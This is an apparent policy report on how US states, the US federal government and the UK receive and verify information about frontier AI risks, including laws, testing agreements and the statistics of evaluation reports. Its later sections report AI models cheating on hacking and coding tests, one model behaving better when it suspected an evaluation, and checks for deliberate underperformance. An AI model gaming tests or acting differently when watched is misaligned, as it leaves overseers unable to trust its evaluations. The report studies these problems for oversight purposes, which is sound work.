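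State politicians and companies have already started to push for more. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

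### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's definitions almost word for word, including the one for critical safety incidents, so they set the same high threshold for what counts as one.

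| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Agency that receives reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
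| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

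The definition limits the effect of the shorter deadlines because it excludes most events from reporting. The "reasonable belief" wording is still an improvement, because in California a company might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its own investigation is over.

New York's main advantage is that its new office can make rules. It can consider requiring more information from developers, such as details after an incident or copies of safety frameworks, without going back to the legislature. If the first summaries contain too little information to be useful, the office could probably ask for better ones. Developers must report every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, a phrase California's law does not include. Large developers will pay the office's running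 costs, so it will not have to compete with other state programmes for all of its money.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. It contains no safety information, but it names someone responsible for answering officials' questions. Illinois has a similar requirement.

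New York also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from its act during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept the audit requirement, which WSGR Data Advisor calls a first for a US state AI law. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require auditors to read these on its premises without taking copies or notes.

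The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not whether its model is safe, and does not have to run any tests. But the law requires a company to follow its own framework and not to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, so a diligent auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the published summary matches the results. This would be the first routine check of that kind in any of the three states.

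Illinois will see less than the auditor. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and send it to the agency and the Attorney General. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may redact it then too. Illinois also requires companies to publish their result summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should make it easier to compare companies, but it doesn't show whether their claims are supported.

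A future federal law could change who gets incident reports. All three laws let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state agency has designated one. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time, but California would not, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

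### Trusting companies and verifying what they report

The reasoning behind SB 53 goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as its lead writer, sets out the argument in more detail. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The proposed solution is to produce better evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well the safeguards work.

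The first half of this describes SB 53 well, but the second half is closer to a goal. The law does not let Cal OES demand transcripts, repeat a test, examine a model or send in an auditor. Its staff can check from the documents alone that a report exists, arrived on time, covers the required topics and fits the company's framework, but not whether a score is right or whether the testers tried hard enough.

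The Carnegie writers seem to recognise this. They say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic questions as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. This is a fairly candid assessment, since several of them, including Singer, worked on the original California report and have a stake in the idea. One has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic.

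John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of heavy regulation, also supports mandatory transparency. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and he values how it holds developers to their safety commitments. This works best for commitments that outsiders can check, such as a promise to publish an assessment by a certain date. It is very hard to tell from a company's own summary whether it tested a model "rigorously".

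California's best source of independent information may be the companies' own employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share them with directors every quarter. An employee who had read the transcripts could tell the Attorney General that a published summary was misleading, which Cal OES could not detect from the summary alone.

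## What do the US federal government and the UK learn by agreement?

The US federal government once required more of AI developers than California does now. A 2023 executive order required the most advanced developers to send it the results of their red-teaming. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and federal agencies have since relied on agreements in which developers let officials test their models. The UK has relied on agreements with developers from the start.

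Developers can decline to join these agreements, and the US government now publishes very little about what it tests for or finds.

| Arrangement | What reaches the government | Who sees it | If a developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers' own red-teaming results, and facts about training and security | Commerce Department | Possible prosecution |
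| Commerce Department testing agreements (since 2024) | Access to major new models before and after release | CAISSI, which also reports informally to the White House | No legal penalty |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (since August 2026) | Access for up to 30 days to models with advanced hacking abilities | The National Security Agency and other agencies | No penalty in the order, but the government has other powers |
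| White House Accord (since September 2026) | No test results | Each company's board receives the audit reports | No legal penalty |
| UK testing agreements (since 2023) | Access to models, sometimes before release | AISI | No legal penalty, and AISI can still test the public version |

### The order that required test results

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine.

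The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attackers, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report only the results of tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

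In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would say whether it had trained such a model, or planned to within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule would also cover owners of very large computing clusters. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would meet either threshold.

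This design had an advantage over the later state laws. Officials would have written the questions, so they could have asked what a score meant or how hard the testers had tried, and they would have heard about some models before training began. But they still could not have tested the model to check the answers.

Very little is known about what the government collected. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel developers to report, especially on safety tests, and the department ran a pilot survey that year. The department does not appear to have published the answers or the number of companies that replied. Few if any models had crossed the threshold by then, so companies may have had little to report.

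The proposed rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift since then from AI safety, such as whether systems act in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

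The unit now called CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, while the reporting duty was still in force. The agreements gave the unit access to each company's major new models before and after release, and they remained in effect after the change of president. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Neither set of agreements includes Meta or Amazon.

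Testing can reveal things that the developer does not know and so cannot report. In 2025 the unit had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. OpenAI later said that an attacker could have used them to take control of a user's session about half the time, and that it fixed them within one business day.

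But access to a model doesn't give the government the developer's own results. A company may have tested a model for months, with far more staff and computing power than a government team has, and seen it misbehave in situations that the team would not think to create. As publicly described, the agreements cover access to models and include little about what else a company must share. An agency with both the model and the company's full results would be in a much better position than one with either alone.

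It has also become harder to know who uses the unit's findings. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISSI's staff were informally reporting to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. This arrangement could get a worrying result quickly to someone with the power to act, but it also risks letting officials with political or commercial aims influence which models the unit tests or how it describes them.

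The unit used to publish some of this work. It released an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and, in November 2025, a review of cheating in its own tests. In 2026 it stopped issuing public reports. It may still be testing, but outsiders can no longer see how it tests or compare its findings with a developer's system card. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency about testing, so the unit did not break them by ending its public reports.

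State officials are also worse off, because Cal OES itself has no power to test models, and a federal evaluation would have been one of the few independent sources it could compare with a developer's summary.

### A framework for testing models before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of new models. It works roughly like this:

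1. The government develops a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model meets it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
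4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers have something similar.

The order does not require developers to hand over their own test results. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions, including about red-teaming, but the order does not specify this. The order also has no equivalent of the EU's notice requirement for very large models, so the government might not learn about a model if its developer chose not to mention it.

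The classified tests cover only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or deceived its users. CAISI's agreements could fill some of this gap, but the order does not require them to.

Thirty days is a reasonable but tight window. It contains about 21 working days, and the EU's Code of Practice suggests allowing at least 20 for most evaluations. A government team that tested for the whole period would have almost no time to discuss the results with the developer before the first partners received the model. But the public release may come later, which would leave more time for fixes.

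The NSA has an unusual amount of power over the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsiders to catch mistakes. The criticism seems fair, because CAISI found models cheating in its own hacking tests only by going back through the logs, and fewer people can do that when a test is classified. Developers should still not see the test questions, for good reason, but that reason doesn't justify hiding the rules about who reviews the results.

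### What is public about the framework

The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Even the companies involved seem to have had trouble consulting the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that they were essentially relying on memory of what the White House had presented. The framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models before release.

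One of the few details to emerge was that the review does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the top models from American developers. A test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed model of the same ability, because a developer can restrict a closed model after a bad result, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption may have seemed a sensible way to save effort because open models were still less capable.

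On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own rules.

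The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

Secrecy may also weaken the framework, which depends on companies volunteering. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. America's allies cannot easily build on it either, since they have no more access to it than the public, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

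The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, as screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

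Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has reviewed, how many met the threshold, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. The government could publish most of this without revealing any test questions.

### Can a company really say no?

The order bars using the framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with criteria too narrow and reviews too short to identify the risks.

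In practice, developers may find it hard to refuse. TechTarget questioned whether the review would stay voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts, a group that includes most large developers. The government also has powers that do not depend on the order. In mid-June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and officials approved access case by case.

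高 (2026) describes these events in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system". In her view, companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

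The companies that attended the White House's briefing on 4 August knew what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. That probably made them more willing to cooperate. But it also gives developers a reason to be careful about what they volunteer, because they don't know which results could lead the government to restrict a model. They would at least know this if the government published a threshold.

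Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is usually sceptical of regulation. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and he expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies at least knew which models the order covered and what they had to report.

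### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
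- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the others.

None of these layers sends a test result to the government. The auditor's findings go to the board, so a federal official could confirm that a company had hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to send the state at least a redacted version of the audit report.

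The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

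These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. The roadmaps might also be useful, depending on how specific they are. But a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had looked at any model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It contains no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows the measures to be made law eventually.

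### How the UK tests models

The UK government has the longest record of testing frontier models by agreement. AISI began testing in November 2023 and tests some models before release, when its findings can still change what the developer does. In July 2024 the government announced plans to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still needs their consent to test their models.

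AISI tests whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, hack, or act for long periods without supervision. It also tests how models affect people, such as how far they can manipulate people's beliefs, and attacks the developer's safeguards to see how easily they fail. This range is much wider than the one in Executive Order 14409.

AISI can examine a model only as deeply as its developer allows. For some of AISI's tests in 2025, OpenAI provided versions of its models without certain safeguards and let testers read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. This access helps testers find out why a safeguard failed. A tester with only the public product would often see a refusal and have to guess whether the model lacked the ability or was just declining to use it.

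Time for testing is often short. AISI's early account of its methods described a three-tier pilot system in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier leads to more intensive testing at the next.

| Tier | What AISI does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report |
| 2 | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
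| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people with a task | Several weeks |

Testing a model in all three tiers could easily take more than a month. The models with the biggest jump in ability are the most likely to need the third tier, and companies are often in a hurry to release them. AISI named rigorous testing on a tight timetable as a key challenge.

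Testing in tiers also means that if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, AISI may never start the slower tests that would have found it. AISI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how reliably quick tests predict the results of thorough ones. It also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out everything that a determined attacker could get from a model. A reassuring result from a government tester, like one from a developer, may therefore mean only that the tests failed to bring out a dangerous ability.

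AISI has some advantages in interpreting results. It runs the same tests on many companies' models, so it can see whether a new model is unusual, while a developer mostly knows its own models. It also compares scores with those of human experts or beginners, depending on the threat. AISI had started to define its own thresholds, aiming to decide in advance which results should lead to action. In the EU, each developer sets these thresholds for itself.

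#### Where the results go

Developers get detailed feedback, including specific attacks that worked, so they can repair their safeguards. OpenAI, for example, received more than a dozen reports from AISI in 2025 on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and some of them led to fixes. Such feedback is probably the clearest practical benefit of the UK's approach.

AISI's tests are also meant to inform ministers. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety. It repeats tests over time so that officials can see how quickly AI abilities are growing and adjust policy. But outsiders see little of its advice to ministers, so it is hard to tell whether a test led a minister to change a policy or only produced a short summary that the minister didn't act on.

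The public sees only some of what the two governments learn. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI also publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and some results for named models, such as the rates of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. No law requires AISI to publish anything about a particular model, so if it publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish, or never tested the model.

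If a company refuses early access, AISI can still test the model after release, as it does with publicly available systems to get figures for comparison. But it couldn't warn the developer about problems before release, and the model's safeguards could hide some of what it can do.

### Agreements or a law?

Agreements are much faster to set up than laws. The White House had its framework ready within 60 days of the order, whereas the EU could not enforce its rules on frontier models until a year after they took effect. Agreements are also easier to change when the tests change.

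Engineers will probably also speak more freely to a testing team than to an agency that can fine their employer. They may admit that they don't understand a result, or hand over an unfinished safeguard for officials to try to break.

Supporters also say that agreements give deeper access, which is only partly true. The EU's legal powers to test a model go further than anything in the American or British arrangements, but the Commission needs specific grounds to use them. AISI and CAISI can test a model early without suspecting a problem, if the company agrees. This routine access is more useful for finding unexpected problems before release than a stronger power that requires specific grounds.

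Under these agreements, a developer that disagrees with the government can shorten the testing period, withhold the version of its model that has no safeguards, or stop cooperating. It is most likely to be tempted when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor, which is also when the government most needs to test the model. The developers that never signed an agreement may also be the least careful. Companies have kept their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House unevenly, so there is little reason to assume that all of them will keep the newer ones.

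A law would also protect companies from the government. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House in the summer of 2026 to ask what standards it used to assess models and to question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. According to 高's report, they wanted clear and transparent rules instead of changing, ad hoc instructions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected in Fortune (2026) to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

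Making reporting compulsory would not necessarily let the public check the results, which weakens one argument for a law. The EU's Model Reports are compulsory for companies that sign the Code, but the public cannot read them. AISI has published results for named models without having any legal powers. In Washington, the current administration has chosen to keep results secret, and a law would change that only if Congress required publication.

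On the whole, agreements seem better at helping officials understand and check a result, while a law is better at ensuring they receive one and can act on it. A government could combine the two by passing a law that guarantees access to models but leaves the testing to a technical team that cannot impose fines.

Some developers already support something close to this. Anthropic favours mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and would let the government block dangerous models, according to 高. OpenAI wants Congress to set a single national standard that replaces the states' rules. Google prefers an independent body, with industry backing and federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. Companies have commercial reasons for these positions, and a national standard could be weaker than the state laws it replaced. Congress is considering several proposals, including the bipartisan FRONTIER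 Act and a discussion draft that would set out transparency requirements and security testing for frontier models.

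## How much can an expert learn from a report without testing the model?

Cal OES has no power to test models, and the EU's AI Office needs specific grounds before it can, so their staff will usually have to judge a model from documents. An expert can learn a fair amount from these documents about what a model can do. Learning what it can't do is much harder, because this requires details of the testing that a summary can easily leave out.

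### What 50 failures rule out

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. An expert who reads a transcript of a model finding a software flaw and using it to break in doesn't need to see a second attempt, provided the expert has ruled out cheating.

Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer asks a model 50 times to break into a test network, and it fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 1% would still fail all 50 attempts about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

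A statistician can work out which success rates the result rules out by finding the rate at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is about 5.8%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5.8%. This is a much weaker claim than "the model can't do this". A shortcut called the "rule of three" is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 6% here.

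Whether a small success rate matters depends on how often people try. At a true rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts would yield about 100 successes, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. That many attempts may be practical for an automated test, but not when a chemist has to grade each answer.

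Even then, the 5.8% applies only to the prompts and tools that the developer tried. An attacker with better instructions or extra software might have a much higher success rate, and nobody could calculate that rate from the 50 attempts.

Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model make poor choices in an open-ended research task and Anthropic had shared a little evidence of its own. This judgement seems reasonable, but an official who read only the conclusion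 might think the tests had established it.

### Is the new model really safer?

Suppose a system card lists a failure rate of 3.1% for a new model and 3.3% for the old one, each based on 1,000 independent scenarios. That is 31 failures for the new model and 33 for the old one. Two equally safe models would differ by at least two failures in more than 80% of such comparisons. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 percentage points either way, more than seven times the difference itself. The developer would need around 60,000 scenarios for each model to distinguish a gap this small from chance.

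A reader who has only the percentages can't work any of this out, because 3.1% could mean one failure in 32 scenarios and 3.3% could mean one in 30.

The scenarios also need to be independent. A developer might write 50 situations and reword each of them 20 times to get 1,000 scenarios. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a situation, the developer has only 50 independent observations per model, and the margin of error grows to about 7 points. A large change, such as a fall from 39% to 3%, would be clear even with 50 scenarios per model.

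The number of tests also affects how much a single result means. Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. If a developer compared two identical models on 212 benchmarks at the usual 95% confidence level, about ten would show a statistically significant difference by chance. The developer could make one model look better or worse than the other by choosing which of those ten to report. Readers need to know how many tests the developer ran, including the ones it didn't report.

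### Effort, versions and safeguards

A test score depends on both the model and elicitation, which is how testers draw out the model's abilities. Testers who give a model one attempt and a basic prompt will usually get weaker performance than testers who give it tools, extra training and a hundred attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get and what a more determined user could get.

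METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, half the time the EU Code suggests for most evaluations. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on Anthropic's scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR disclosed all of this, so a reader can judge how much to trust its conclusion.

Computing power adds to the gap. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Peter Wildeford guesses, very roughly, that companies use their own models with 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do. If that is even close, an outsider's test of the same model could badly underestimate what the company can do with it. One of the most useful things a report can include is how the score changed as testers used more computing power. If doubling it raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the testers had probably not reached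 the model's limit.

Reports also need to identify which version the developer tested, because a model can change a lot during training. METR compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparison might not hold for the finished model. A report can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described its models as of 15 July, and the company had a newer one ready for release by early September.

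Safeguards also make results harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 40 out of 100 dangerous biology questions without its safeguards, and to one out of 100 with them. An ordinary user could get roughly one useful answer, but someone who stole the model or broke its safeguards could get 40. An official who saw only the result with safeguards might think the model knew little about dangerous biology, when the public was relying almost entirely on the safeguards for protection.

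Those safeguards may not work as the developer thinks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of the related chemical and biological risk, though only to "low". Anyone who read its results with safeguards during those months would have assumed more protection than there was.

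#### Why the threshold is where it is

A reader also needs to know why a developer chose its danger threshold. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at the point where AI's own contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company treats this as a "potential early warning" of the danger that worries it most. In that scenario, AI research speeds itself up until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

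A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is not much more reassuring than 2.1, because nothing in particular happens at 2. An official should mostly care about how fast the number is rising. Without the explanation, they could take "below the threshold" to mean there is no cause for concern.

### Models that suspect a test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. In December 2026, AISI reported that one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so a low failure rate in a test could understate how often the model fails elsewhere.

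Anthropic saw this happen in an experiment that Mowshowitz also quotes. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by whatever means worked. On a coding test called ImpossibleCode, the model then cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test of cheating. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing not to cheat because that was the desired behaviour in the evaluation. Before this training, the wording had hardly affected how often the model cheated. A tester who announced the purpose of the test would therefore have underestimated the problem in the model that had learned to cheat.

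Suppose a model goes through 1,000 scenarios without misbehaving, which would normally rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, and always behaves well when it suspects one, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't. With 40 clean results, its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as about 7%.

This is the worst case. The model might have behaved just as well without suspecting a test, but the score doesn't show whether it would have. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, though that reasoning may be incomplete. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

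A model might do badly on purpose in tests of ability. METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found this unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. So a developer's written answers can help with some of these problems if the expert writes the questions.

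### How complete are the reports?

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It assessed whether the section gave enough information and whether its argument was rigorous, and recommended improvements. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR thought the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

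Many of the problems were in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter quite a lot in a small survey. METR could spot the mistake only because it had seen more than the published text.

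Anthropic also focused its argument on full automation and did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced every researcher.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. An official without that evidence would not have had adequate grounds for believing the conclusion, even though it was correct.

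METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

Reading the developer's internal version also has limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report from the internal document alone and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

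### What METR could see in the autumn of 2026

METR had much more information for two documents it published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then compared the evidence with what Anthropic had told the public in August.

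METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's internal use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

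METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its assessment is therefore a good example of how much experts can learn without testing a model if they have the company's records and can question the people who produced them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

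| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing which models to include and from the assumption about how hard the tasks are. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An official who saw "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)" in a summary could easily think the interval covered all the uncertainty.

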